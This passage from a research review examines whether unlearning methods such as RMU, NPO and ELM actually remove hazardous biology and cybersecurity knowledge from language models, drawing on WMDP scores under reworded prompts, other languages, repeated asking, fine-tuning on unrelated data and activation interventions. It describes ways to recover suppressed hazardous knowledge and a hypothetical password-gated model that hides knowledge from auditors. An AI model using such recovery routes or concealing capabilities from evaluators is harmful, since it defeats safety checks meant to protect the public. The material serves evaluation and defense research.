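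| Llama, LLMU, cybersecurity | 1.0 → 17.8 | 2 → 38 | 51.4 → 46.8 | 25.5 → 33.3 |
| Llama, LLMU, biology | 3.0 → 37.4 | 5 → 77 | 59.4 → 48.6 | 26.7 → 43.2 |
| Zephyr, LLMU, biology | 18.5 → 22.0 | 27 → 36 | 68.9 → 60.5 | 36.8 → 37.9 |
| Zephyr, RMU, biology | 14.6 → 27.4 | 37 → 78 | 39.1 → 35.0 | 30.3 → 32.8 |
| Zephyr, RMU, cybersecurity | 10.6 → 24.1 | 27 → 65 | 39.8 → 37.3 | 28.9 → 32.9 |

Accuracy on answered questions fell in all five rows, so every rise in overall accuracy came from answering more often. If the models gave the same answers as before to the questions they had already answered, Llama with LLMU got about 48% of its additional biology answers right, nearly twice the rate of guessing, and Zephyr with RMU got about 31% right. Doshi and Stickland treat anything below 35% as too close to chance to be useful, and Zephyr's overall biology accuracy of 35.0% is at that limit. Llama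 with RMU did not exceed 35% under any changed prompt.

Li and colleagues, who published the Zephyr model with RMU, tested it by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters. It scored 31.2% on biology and 28.2% on cybersecurity, close to the 30.3% and 28.9% in the last column. So where the model gave no usable answer, its letter probabilities were probably little better than a guess. The missing answers made its score too low but did not hide much knowledge.

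The percentages look dramatic partly because of how Doshi and Stickland chose their models. Except for the published Zephyr model, they searched through checkpoints saved during training until they found one that scored below 20% and had kept acceptable general ability. A model that guesses on every question scores about 25%, which is too high to qualify, so the search favoured models that often gave no answer. Each score under changed prompts is also the best result from many prompts, which inflates it. The results do not include the original models under the changed prompts, so nobody can calculate the interaction from them.

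### Format effects and an exception

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tried similar prompt changes on the WMDP biology questions with eight unlearning methods and three model families. They counted each unusable reply as 25% correct, as in the last column above, so unusable replies alone could not lower a score below chance. They also compared the probabilities of the answer letters.

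The original Zephyr-7B scored 66.5%. After RMU, only 40% of its replies were in the right format, and about 40% of those were correct. After another method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), 90% of replies were in the right format but only about 30% were correct. Both unlearned models scored about 30% overall, but the RMU model failed mostly because of formatting and the ELM model mostly because of wrong answers.

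When Jang and colleagues put unrelated filler text before each question, the ELM model's score rose to 57.3%. If the models guessed whenever they lacked the answer, the original had 55% of the answers and the ELM model with filler had 43%. Without the filler, the ELM model gave usable answers to nine questions in ten, so a format effect cannot explain the rise. The unrelated filler could not have supplied the answers either, so the knowledge must have been in the weights.

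Scores for the other seven methods barely changed. Three of these methods, including RMU, had also preserved the model's general ability. The other four had reduced it, and Jang and colleagues suspect that this damage partly explains why the scores for those four were stable.

Jang and colleagues conclude that output format explains many of the recoveries reported earlier better than retrieved knowledge does. In their tests, written answers and letter probabilities gave closely related accuracies, so unusable replies do not seem to have concealed correct choices. Doshi and Stickland's figures agree with this conclusion for RMU. They agree less well for LLMU, which was not among the eight methods Jang and colleagues tested, because Llama's additional answers were right much more often than guesses would be.

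A model that declines to answer a question may still know the answer, which is easier to see when the test includes an option to decline. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option to the WMDP biology questions, saying that the model did not know. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time and the RMU model 62.5%. A model trained with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats hazardous text as an example of what not to write, chose it 94.2% of the time. The paper takes this as evidence that NPO effectively removes the knowledge, but it shows only that the model declines. An evaluator would still have to remove the fifth option to find out which of the other four the model would choose. The NPO model also often wrote gibberish, so it may have been damaged more broadly.

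### Multiple choice and open questions

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) observes that tests of whether a capability is gone have mostly used multiple choice. Open questions can give different results, even for a model that has not been unlearned. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, rewrote the WMDP questions without their options and put them to Llama-3.1-8B ten times each. The model refused many of these open questions but almost none of the multiple-choice versions. Its multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions it usually refused in open form as on those it never refused, so refusing an open question did not indicate that it would fail the multiple-choice version.

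Some unlearning methods train a model to behave in just this way. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) tested methods on facts about 200 famous people. One method, rejection tuning, trains the model to answer questions about a person by saying it has no such information. In Llama-3-8B, this lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 58% on plain questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank sentences, and only 6% on multiple-choice questions (from 71.5% to 67.4%). Ye and colleagues attribute such gaps to the form of the training examples. The model had learned to decline plain questions, but its training had not discouraged it from choosing the letter of the correct option.

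Gradient ascent, trained on ordinary prose about the same people, lowered scores by 42%, 49% and 20% on the three kinds of question. If a model that knows nothing gives each of four options 25%, only the part of a multiple-choice score above 25% can disappear. Measured on that part, gradient ascent's fall on multiple choice is 31% rather than 20%, which removes much of its apparent dependence on the form of the question. The same correction raises rejection tuning's fall from 6% to 9%, still a small fraction of its effect on plain questions.

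Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, make the same complaint about models that handle images and text. They argue that a low score can combine real forgetting with refusal, guessing and general damage, and that a model that has forgotten an answer should not consistently rank it last, because avoiding it also takes knowledge. Their own method seems to have this problem. It lowered one model's multiple-choice accuracy from 49.2% to 1.7%, far below chance. Either the model avoided the correct options or the scoring counted refusals as errors, and neither would show that the model had lost the knowledge.

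For a hazard benchmark, these results favour multiple choice over open questions as a test of removal, at least for methods that teach refusals, but they do not favour relying on a single multiple-choice format. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) uses six formats to score models on questions they should have forgotten. The formats differ in details such as line breaks and how strongly the prompt reminds the model that it may decline.

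### Other languages

To say how much knowledge is left, an evaluator needs to know how a model would behave if it had never learned the facts. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, could measure this because they first trained the facts into their models themselves. Most of the facts concerned invented people. For each model they trained a counterpart without the facts to be forgotten, and then calculated

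$$R = \frac{p_{\text{unlearned}} - p_{\text{never}}}{p_{\text{trained}} - p_{\text{never}}}$$

where each $p$ is the average probability that a model gives to the correct answers. The subscripts refer to the model after unlearning, the counterpart that never saw the facts, and the model before unlearning. An $R$ of 0 means that the unlearned model is as ignorant as its counterpart, and an $R$ of 1 means that unlearning achieved nothing.

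Skow and colleagues ran the unlearning in one language, stopped when the facts were nearly inaccessible in that language, and tested the model in up to 173 others. They count a language as covered if $R$ is at most 0.1.

| Method | Other languages covered | $R$ in the worst language |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 71% | 0.26 |
| SimNPO (a variant of NPO) | 30% | 0.49 |
| RMU | 18% | 0.75 |

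Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the unwanted facts with ordinary training on others. It covered the most languages, but when question and answer were both in another language, it pushed the correct answers on average below their level in the model that had never seen them. Ignorance alone would not explain this, just as it would not explain a score far below 25% on a four-option test.

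Changing a question's alphabet could be enough to get around unlearning. After unlearning with Hindi questions in Latin letters, the probability of the right answer to one such question fell from 0.54 to less than 0.001. When the same question was written in Hindi's usual script, the probability fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. Rewording within a language also mattered. In all three model families, paraphrases that changed the modal verb left the most access to the unlearned knowledge.

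This is strong evidence of residual knowledge, because the comparison with a model that never learned the facts rules out guessing and a general ability to pick plausible answers. The finding is harder to apply to hazardous knowledge, because the models had learned these facts in a short extra round of training, mostly in a single language, whereas a model learns virology from many texts during its main training. RMU did worst here but was among the best on WMDP. This may be because RMU was applied to whole papers about a subject on WMDP and to a limited list of facts here, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

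A more recent method does not show this weakness on WMDP. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) reports scores between 24.43% and 24.67% on the biology questions in English, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Prompts designed to bypass safeguards raised the score to at most 26.55%, which is within the range of guessing.

The four language scores differ by about three questions out of 1,273, whereas independent guesses would typically spread over about 30. So the model probably gave much the same answers in every language, and it may simply have favoured one letter. That is compatible with complete removal, but also with a model that knows the answers and has become stuck, which a score near 25% cannot rule out.

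### The worst of many paraphrases

In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails every version of the question. Their main test has 100 questions about five historical events, such as the Salem witch trials, with 15 paraphrases of each. They ask every paraphrase both alone and after three other questions with their answers. The model has to supply a name, date or place, so lucky guesses are rare. This rule would be useless on a four-option test, because a model making a new guess each time would almost certainly pick the right letter at least once.

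The rule raised scores after unlearning by up to 43% compared with asking each question once, apparently in percentage points, but it also raised the original model's score by 31%. On a second set of questions, about famous people, the original model gained 17% and the unlearned ones gained between 6% and 28%, so some unlearned models gained less than the original. Most of the increase would therefore come from asking any model many times. Someone who tested only the unlearned model would have attributed the full 43% to failed unlearning, although at most 12 points were specific to unlearning.

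Certifying that knowledge was removed still depends on how much remains, whatever caused the rise. Under the strict rule, the original model knew 76% of the historical answers. After unlearning, 12% remained with RMU and 32% with SimNPO. The method that Singh and colleagues propose left none, but it trains the model to reply "No idea" to these questions. A zero on open questions could therefore mean that the refusal carries over to new wordings, not that the facts are gone. On the questions about famous people, the same method left 6% in ordinary question form and 16% in fill-in-the-blank sentences.

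Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026) show in *Cascade* that a model can refuse to answer while retaining much of the underlying knowledge. They trained one model to say that it did not know certain facts about invented authors. Its replies then had little overlap with the correct answers, but it still gave those answers an average probability of 0.79, compared with 0.95 before this training and 0.12 in a model that had never seen the facts.

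Yu and colleagues also tested several unlearning methods with five kinds of reworded question. The model trained with NPO never reproduced a forgotten answer exactly, but the wording of its replies overlapped with the correct answers by an average of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers interpret this as partial recovery. That interpretation is doubtful because a model that had never seen the facts scored higher, 0.39, on the ordinary questions, though the two figures may not be comparable. Answers about authors share a good deal of wording whether or not they are right.

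### Asking again

In Pan and Wang (2026), *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, the model answers a WMDP biology question and the user then asks it to reconsider, without saying whether the answer was right. This is one of the few tests here that includes both the original and unlearned models before and after the prompt changes, so the four scores can be compared to see whether the change affects unlearned models differently. "NPO with retention" in the table is NPO combined with ordinary training on harmless text.

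| Model | First answer | After reconsidering | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 66.9% | 65.5% | 57.4% |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 25.0% | 41.5% | 24.8% |
| Llama, NPO with retention | 25.4% | 52.8% | 30.0% |
| Llama, RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| Zephyr, original | 62.8% | 55.3% | 55.2% |
| Zephyr, NPO with retention | 25.5% | 36.6% | 23.5% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 32.1% | 29.2% | 54.3% |

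For Llama unlearned with NPO, the interaction is about 29 points. The request to reconsider raised the unlearned model's score by 27 points and lowered the original model's by one, as in the invented case B. The gain can't be explained by the request being a better way of asking in general, because the original model did not benefit.

The last column shows that gradient ascent and NPO had also lowered MMLU scores nearly to chance. These models had lost the ability to answer almost any multiple-choice question, and a developer who checked general ability would have rejected them. The recovery shows that the damage affected answering more than knowledge, but it does not show that a usable unlearned model retains this much hidden knowledge.

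Another of Pan and Wang's tests supports this account. They told the model when its first answer was wrong and prevented it from choosing the same option again. Guessing would score 50% on this test, because a guesser gets a quarter of the questions right at first and a third of the rest on the second attempt. Llama after gradient ascent reached 75.7%, and 67.5% of its second attempts were right, about twice the rate of guessing. If it either knew an answer or guessed among the three remaining options, it knew the answers to about 51% of the questions it had first got wrong. The same reasoning implies that the original model knew 56% of the answers on the full test, so the unlearned model kept nearly all of that knowledge, although its first answers showed almost none of it.

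That first answer may often have been the same letter for every question. Elsewhere in the study, six unlearned models each score exactly 24.67%, or 314 of 1,273 questions, in at least one condition. Random guessing would be unlikely to produce the same score so often, but models that always chose one letter would all get this score if that letter were the correct answer to 314 questions.

RMU differed from the other methods in both tests. It was the only method that preserved MMLU performance, and its scores did not rise when the user asked it to reconsider. Its second attempts were right 36.8% of the time on Llama and 34.9% on Zephyr, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Pan and Wang suspect that this stability reflects rigidity more than deeper removal, because the RMU models also changed their answers less often when told they were wrong. Their experiments with stronger training partly support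 this. As they increased the strength of gradient ascent and NPO, both recovery and the models' tendency to change any answer declined. Rigidity doesn't fully explain the second attempts, though, because the test forced the models to choose a new answer and their choices were still close to random.

### When the topic itself disrupts the model

Changing the prompt can also lower an unlearned model's score on questions it should still be able to answer. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) replaced one wrong option in harmless MMLU questions with the name of a virus that appears often in the texts used for unlearning, and left the correct option where it was. The original Zephyr-7B generally did slightly better, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. The RMU version's accuracy dropped by 28% to near chance.

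Pan and Wang found a similar effect within a conversation. Llama with RMU scored 55% on MMLU with no prior conversation, 61% after a conversation on a harmless subject, and 23% after discussing several WMDP questions. RMU's disruption of activations apparently spreads from the hazardous words to the text that follows them.

The method thus seems to respond to a topic rather than to individual facts. *SHRED* (2026) adds evidence for this by searching the unlearning texts for the longer words in each correct WMDP answer. Only 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers had at least one such word in the texts, compared with 92.9% for biology, and many of the matches were coincidental. Removing only the facts in those texts would therefore leave many cybersecurity questions answerable. If the score still falls to chance, the method has affected much more of the subject than the texts cover.

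An expert persona could set off the same reaction, because the description of a virologist contains the kind of vocabulary that RMU trains on. Placed before a question, that description might disrupt the model further, on harmless questions as well as hazardous ones, whereas in ordinary models the role of historian restored the score lost under the disabled persona. If the virologist persona did disrupt the model, an evaluator who saw no rise in score would learn little about whether the knowledge was still there. A persona without biological vocabulary, such as a worried parent, might have a different effect. These predictions are based on the mechanism and have not been tested.

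Suppression can even depend on the heading above a benchmark question. Thaker and colleagues examined an early version of a method called ECO, in which a classifier picks out hazardous questions and the system then scrambles the model's input. The classifier had learned to rely on the one-line heading that the standard testing program puts above each question. Headings for the harmless questions often included the word "college", and those for WMDP did not. When the researchers removed the heading, the classifier was right only 37% of the time, worse than random guessing. The method had scored very well on WMDP with the headings in place, but ordinary users do not type them.

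### Residual knowledge or artefact

Whether a higher score reveals knowledge depends mainly on the unlearning method. The evidence that the increase is an artefact is strongest for RMU on WMDP. Its scores rise when the model answers more often, the extra answers are not much better than guesses, and two independent teams could not raise the scores much when unanswered questions no longer lowered them. ELM provides the best evidence of residual knowledge, because it was already answering and became far more accurate when irrelevant text was added to the prompt. LLMU on Llama shows both effects, since its first score mostly reflected unanswered questions but the answers it gave after the prompt changed were often right. Gradient ascent and NPO retained a great deal of knowledge in the tests by Pan and Wang, but the models were too damaged to use.

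A score that stays low however the prompt is changed is only limited evidence that a capability was removed, because methods that remove nothing from the weights can also give the same results when prompts are reworded. *ICCU* describes one that uses rules in the prompt to make a model refuse certain requests, and a separate component to recognise which requests the rules cover. The model kept refusing when the researchers paraphrased or translated the requests, because that component compares meanings across languages. Another such method, described in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, gave identical results on original and paraphrased questions.

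## What fine-tuning and internal tests show about knowledge left in the weights

RMU models scored barely higher when researchers reworded the questions, but nobody can try every prompt. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) point out that people used handwritten prompts to extract hazardous knowledge from RMU models that had resisted many automated attacks.

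Deeb and Roger would test the weights instead. They count a fact as removed if the weights would be no different, apart from random variation in training, had the fact been otherwise. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Had it been 1949, the original model would have learned slightly different weights, but after true removal nothing in the weights could reveal which year was right. In symbols,

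$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

where $\theta$ is the weights before unlearning, $U(\theta)$ is the weights afterwards and $Y$ is the answer. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can yet read such facts directly from the weights of a large model. Hong, Yu and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, look for patterns in the weights that encode a concept and check whether unlearning changes them. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimates how much information about the unlearned material remains in a model's internal representations, and finds that models that retain more are easier to attack. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* uses a two-layer network small enough to inspect directly. These methods are more convincing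 when they find knowledge than when they don't. For example, Li and colleagues' classifiers found almost nothing in an RMU model, but other tests recover its knowledge.

### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger's test randomly splits the facts that unlearning should have removed into two groups. The evaluator trains the unlearned model on one group and then asks about the other. The facts have to be independent, so that learning some doesn't help the model answer questions about the rest. For example, the year Juan Carlos became king of Spain gives no clue to the year Pac-Man came out. A model that had really lost the facts would still be guessing about the second group after this training. If the model recovers those answers instead, they must have been in the weights, because the training can't have supplied them.

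The result should also depend less on personas than a prompt test does. Training on correct answers overrides whatever habit was keeping the model's score low, such as declining to answer or imitating someone ignorant, and the evaluator doesn't have to guess which persona would have done the same. However, the final questions still use only one framing, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with personas.

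Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama-3-8B and three kinds of facts that the model had learned in its original training: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and 785 WMDP questions left after they discarded any that seemed to overlap. They applied RMU, gradient difference and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. They then calculated

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after training}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same training}}$$

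The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other abilities. This figure somewhat overstates recovery, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, or 81% of the original's lead over guessing. Even then, unlearning could have removed only a little of the knowledge. The answers about dates came back even after the researchers had applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on material the model was meant to keep fell to 25%. They also tested the Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues had published, and recovered most of its lost accuracy on WMDP.

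Newer methods have improved on these results. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies the same test to unlearned models that start with nearly identical scores and finds that adding its technique leaves less knowledge to recover.

A model can pass the test without having lost the facts. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on some of them might not bring back the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to create a hard case for the test by teaching a model invented birthdays through one half of its layers and then suppressing some of them through the other half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, but the test's training quickly raised it to 83%. Deliberate concealment might work better. A developer could in principle train a model to answer hazardous questions only when the prompt contains a password, and to resist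 further training otherwise. That model would pass the test even though the password would still unlock the answers. The test also works only for separate facts, because a skill such as programming is hard to divide into independent pieces.

Unlearning did better on invented birthdays that the model had learned in a short extra round of training. An early version of the dataset gave some people two different birthdays by mistake, and with that version the test appeared to recover the unlearned dates. After Deeb and Roger corrected the error, recovery rates for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers dropped below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same training, so these two methods may have removed most of the facts. RMU's recovery rate stayed high. Experiments on invented people and authors, which include several of the prompt tests,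 may therefore make some methods look more thorough than they would be on facts from a model's main training.

### Six unlearned versions of one model

In 2026 a small independent project took six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B, all released by other groups, and trained them on arithmetic problems for schoolchildren, which have nothing to do with the hazardous subject. The original Llama-3-8B scored 73.2% on WMDP biology. In the table, ILU is an addition meant to help unlearning survive later training, and IDK-AP is a method that teaches the model to say it doesn't know.

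| Method | Biology before arithmetic | Biology after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |

The RMU model regained 92% of the points it had lost, while its MMLU score fell slightly. School arithmetic contains no virology, so the biology knowledge must still have been in the weights. The result for gradient difference is less clear, because MMLU also rose by about 30 points. The arithmetic training seems to have repaired a model that could hardly answer any multiple-choice question, so it is hard to tell what unlearning had done to biology in particular. Both NPO models wrote incoherent text, so their higher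 scores may reflect a change in which answer letter they favoured.

IDK-AP gained only five points. It may have removed more knowledge, or it may suppress knowledge in a way that training on arithmetic doesn't undo. Its MMLU score also fell by six points during that training, which could have hidden part of any recovery.

The project also tested whether the models were simply refusing to answer. Earlier research had found that refusal depends largely on a single pattern in a model's activations, which a researcher can cancel while the model runs. Cancelling it worked cleanly on only one of the six models, RMU with ILU. That model's refusals of harmful requests dropped from 98% to 0%, but its biology score did not recover, and the 95% interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. So at least in this model, refusal did not explain the lost score, and a persona that only made the model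 more willing to help would probably not restore it.

Cancelling the typical difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on hazardous text did restore knowledge. It raised the RMU model's score from 28.0% to 53.9% and the score of RMU with ILU from 34.3% to 57.9%. MMLU scores stayed level, and cancelling random patterns had no comparable effect.

These gains look smaller when the models are asked to explain their answers. Among answers that changed after this intervention, only 40% in the RMU model and 47% in RMU with ILU had reasoning that supported the correct option. In the rest, the explanation contradicted the choice, made no sense or was irrelevant. But the same models gave supporting reasons for only 60–63% of the questions they had answered correctly throughout, so much of the incoherence comes from damage to the model rather than false recoveries. These percentages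 come from small samples and cover only the intervention that cancelled the pattern. A smaller check after the arithmetic training found something similar, but the assessor knew which answers came from which model.

These results come from one base model and one unrelated dataset, but *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) supports the finding about RMU. It retrained unlearned versions of a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, and RMU regained an average of 27 points across biology and cybersecurity. It also found that some models appeared to resist retraining only because unlearning had badly damaged them.

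### Whether the test teaches the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that a test of this kind may itself teach the model the knowledge it is meant to detect. They trained Phi-1.5 on some questions from a well-known set about invented authors, which was written after the model's release. The model's accuracy on questions about other authors in the set rose significantly, although it could not have known anything about them. The questions evidently shared a pattern that helped the model choose the right options. In Deeb and Roger's test, the same rise would look like recovered knowledge.

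WMDP has regularities of this sort. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right. A model that had lost all its biology could learn this habit from a few hundred examples and appear to recover about 20 points. But it could hardly reach 88% of the original's accuracy. If the original scored 70%, for example, the habit would produce a recovery rate of only 66%. Deeb and Roger's check with the birthdays addresses the problem more directly, because it showed how little a model without the facts gains from the training. They could not run that check on real dates because every available model had already seen them.

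Feng and colleagues extend the objection to prompts. One earlier attack on an unlearned model used a computer search to find a string of 100 tokens that raised its WMDP biology score to nearly 55%. A string of that length, drawn from a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, can carry around 1,500 bits. Specifying the correct letter for 55% of some 1,300 questions takes roughly 1,430 bits, at two bits per letter, so the string was long enough to contain the answers. To show that this can happen, Feng and colleagues trained a small model on the test until it had memorised the questions, then used it to search for a string. Adding that string before the questions raised the score of the ordinary version of the model, which had not memorised them, from 39.9% to 53.8%.

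The string had room for the answers but may not have contained them. The original search used fewer than ten questions, so any help with the other questions had to come from the models themselves. But the search compared the unlearned model with the original, which knew the answers, so some information may have leaked that way. A persona in ordinary words is much less open to this objection, as long as it contains no facts from the subject.

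The arithmetic experiment avoids most of the problem because its training data contained neither biology nor WMDP's answer options. Feng and colleagues themselves mention an experiment in which training an RMU model on five harmless samples raised its biology score from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% the model scored before unlearning. Five samples could not have taught the model hundreds of unrelated answers.

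Feng and colleagues' complaint about formats is harder to answer. When they retrained unlearned models and compared the probabilities of the answer letters, accuracy returned almost to its original level. When they compared the probabilities of each option's full text, accuracy did not recover as fully, particularly after NPO. The string attack similarly scored 53.9% on letters and 26.3% when the model had to write its answer. Recovering accuracy on letters shows that the model has some kind of information that distinguishes the right option from the others, but not that a user could get the answer in words. Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators limit and report how much information a test could add, and that they test every format in which people will use the model.

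### Models that never saw the material

A model without hazardous knowledge can still score above the 25% expected from guessing, because it can rule out silly options or reason from ordinary biology. The best available reference is a model trained in the same way but without the tested material, the kind Skow and colleagues used in their language tests. Such a model never learned the subject, but its score still includes whatever it gains from shortcuts and neighbouring subjects.

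O'Brien and colleagues trained several such models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on data from which they had removed documents about dangerous biology. They compared these models with one of the same design trained on unfiltered data. Some WMDP questions are easy to guess, so they also separated out 405 that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone.

| Training data | All WMDP biology questions | Answerable from the options | Remaining 868 questions |
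|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strict filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Looser filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

A model that had seen little or none of the hazardous material still scored about 40%. If these figures carry over to other models, the scores of around 30% from RMU models are lower than ignorance would explain. This suggests that RMU disrupts the model's ability to handle the questions at all, and that 25% is the wrong target for a developer trying to remove knowledge. IDK-AP's 40.4% after arithmetic training is close to the filtered models' score, so it may reflect guessing rather than remaining knowledge. Confirming this would require a filtered version of Llama-3-8B, which is a stronger model and might guess better.

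The 40% result depends on showing the options together. When O'Brien and colleagues hid the options and compared the probabilities the models assigned to each answer separately, the filtered models fell to chance.

These models also help show how much training raises scores by teaching the test format. O'Brien and colleagues trained one filtered model on almost 100,000 multiple-choice questions with the dangerous biology removed. Its score on the 868 harder questions rose from 33.9% to 35.8%, and the unfiltered model gained about the same. Practice with the format thus adds about two points, compared with the 41 points that the RMU model regained after training on arithmetic.

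The two kinds of model differed even more clearly after training on harmless encyclopedia text. This training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles activations on hazardous text, but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The filtered models also resisted training on roughly 300 million tokens of text about dangerous biology, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. However, they could still use hazardous information in the prompt, and they did well on questions accompanied by a passage containing the answer. So even when knowledge is really absent from the weights, its absence doesn't protect against a user who supplies it.

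Few evaluators can afford such a reference. The computing contract for these training runs cost $476,000, even though the models were much weaker than current ones. The filter is also imperfect. In a test on labelled papers, its keyword list missed about 2% of those it should have caught.

### What relearning speed can show

Even a perfect match with the reference model's answers would not show that a capability had been removed. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they then trained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A model that started from random weights and copied the same outputs learned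 Korean about as slowly as the English-only one. The researchers found the same pattern with multiplication and division.

The experiment used models with only 100 million weights, and an unusual prompt might have revealed a difference between the two. But it shows that a model can answer like one that lacks an ability on everything an evaluator checks and still keep most of what it needs to regain that ability. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) likewise warns that ranking unlearning methods by how closely they match a never-trained model, on the questions used for training, can reward leftover knowledge. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) proposes comparing the models' internal representations as well as their answers.

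*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) treats it as evidence of leftover knowledge if an unlearned model recovers consistently faster than a never-trained model given the same training. A high score after unlimited training is not such evidence, since any model can learn the subject eventually.

Slow relearning doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because a model can be slow to relearn for other reasons. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) rescales some of the weights in O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model without changing any of its answers. In the runs reported, the model then relearned more slowly than a filtered one, although it had lost no knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with gradient ascent to suppress medical knowledge. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their largest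 model, with a billion weights, then needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model with filtering alone. Filtering had already kept most of the knowledge out, so the extra resistance can't measure how much more was missing.

Evidence that knowledge is in the weights doesn't show that a persona could bring it out. Training RMU models on arithmetic recovered knowledge that most changes to the prompt's wording did not. Resistance to prompts might still matter to a company that keeps its weights private, because its users can't retrain the model. Deeb and Roger accept that making knowledge hard enough to reach may suffice for safety, but they prefer to test for removal because evaluators tend to overestimate how well a model resists prompts.

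## How to test for a persona effect and what a certificate could then say

Training on arithmetic shows that an RMU model still has its biology knowledge, but not whether a persona could bring that knowledge out. Testing this would require giving unlearned models personas and asking them hazardous questions, which no published study appears to have done. Two papers from 2026 combine personas with unlearning, but both aim to remove personas, not hazardous knowledge. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models to stop being sycophantic, impolite or evil even when a prompt tells them to be. In *From Facts to Personas*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) made models forget how particular characters talk and what they know.

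*RWKU*, an older benchmark by Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), comes closer to the missing experiment than *PPU-Bench* does. The researchers made models unlearn facts about famous people, then tried nine ways of getting the facts back, including giving the model a role such as historian or scientist. After unlearning by gradient ascent, Llama-3-8B's replies overlapped with the correct answers by 31.6% on plain questions and by 46.7% on average across the nine attacks, compared with 76.4% and 77.7% for the original model. The researchers name four attacks as effective, including multiple choice and a command placed before the question, but role playing is not among them.

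This is mild evidence that an expert role does not restore much. But the attack questions were a separate set, not the plain questions with a role added. The researchers also kept only questions that the original Llama model could answer, so that model's scores could hardly show whether a role helps an ordinary model. So the interaction for roles is still unknown, even for facts about celebrities.

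### The missing experiment

The experiment needs an original model, an unlearned version of it, and a model of the same design that never saw the hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues have already trained matching models on filtered and unfiltered data, so an evaluator would only have to apply unlearning to the unfiltered one. Those models are weak by current standards and may play roles badly, so the comparison between original and unlearned versions would be worth repeating on a stronger model, even if no filtered version of it exists.

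The unlearned model must still be able to write sensibly. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* describes one way to ensure this, which is to stop unlearning once the model's average prediction error on harmless text passes a fixed limit. Beyond that limit, the paper's models repeated single words dozens of times.

The same paper helps when no never-trained model exists. It estimates that a model without the dangerous knowledge would score about 30% on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, assuming 58% accuracy on the harmless ones. Those questions tend to be easier than the rest. If the model got all 20 of them right and guessed on the other 108, its expected score would be (0.25 × 108 + 20) / 128, or about 37%. So a persona that raised an unlearned model's score from 28% to 36% might only have restored harmless knowledge that unlearning had damaged.

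Each model would answer the same questions under several framings:

| Framing | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Plain question | The usual benchmark score |
| Neutral text as long as the personas | The effect of extra text |
| Virology vocabulary without a role | Whether words from the topic disrupt the model |
| Virologist, historian, worried parent or five-year-old as the model's role | The effect of assigned personas |
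| Biosafety officer, school pupil or criminal as the user | The effect of user personas |

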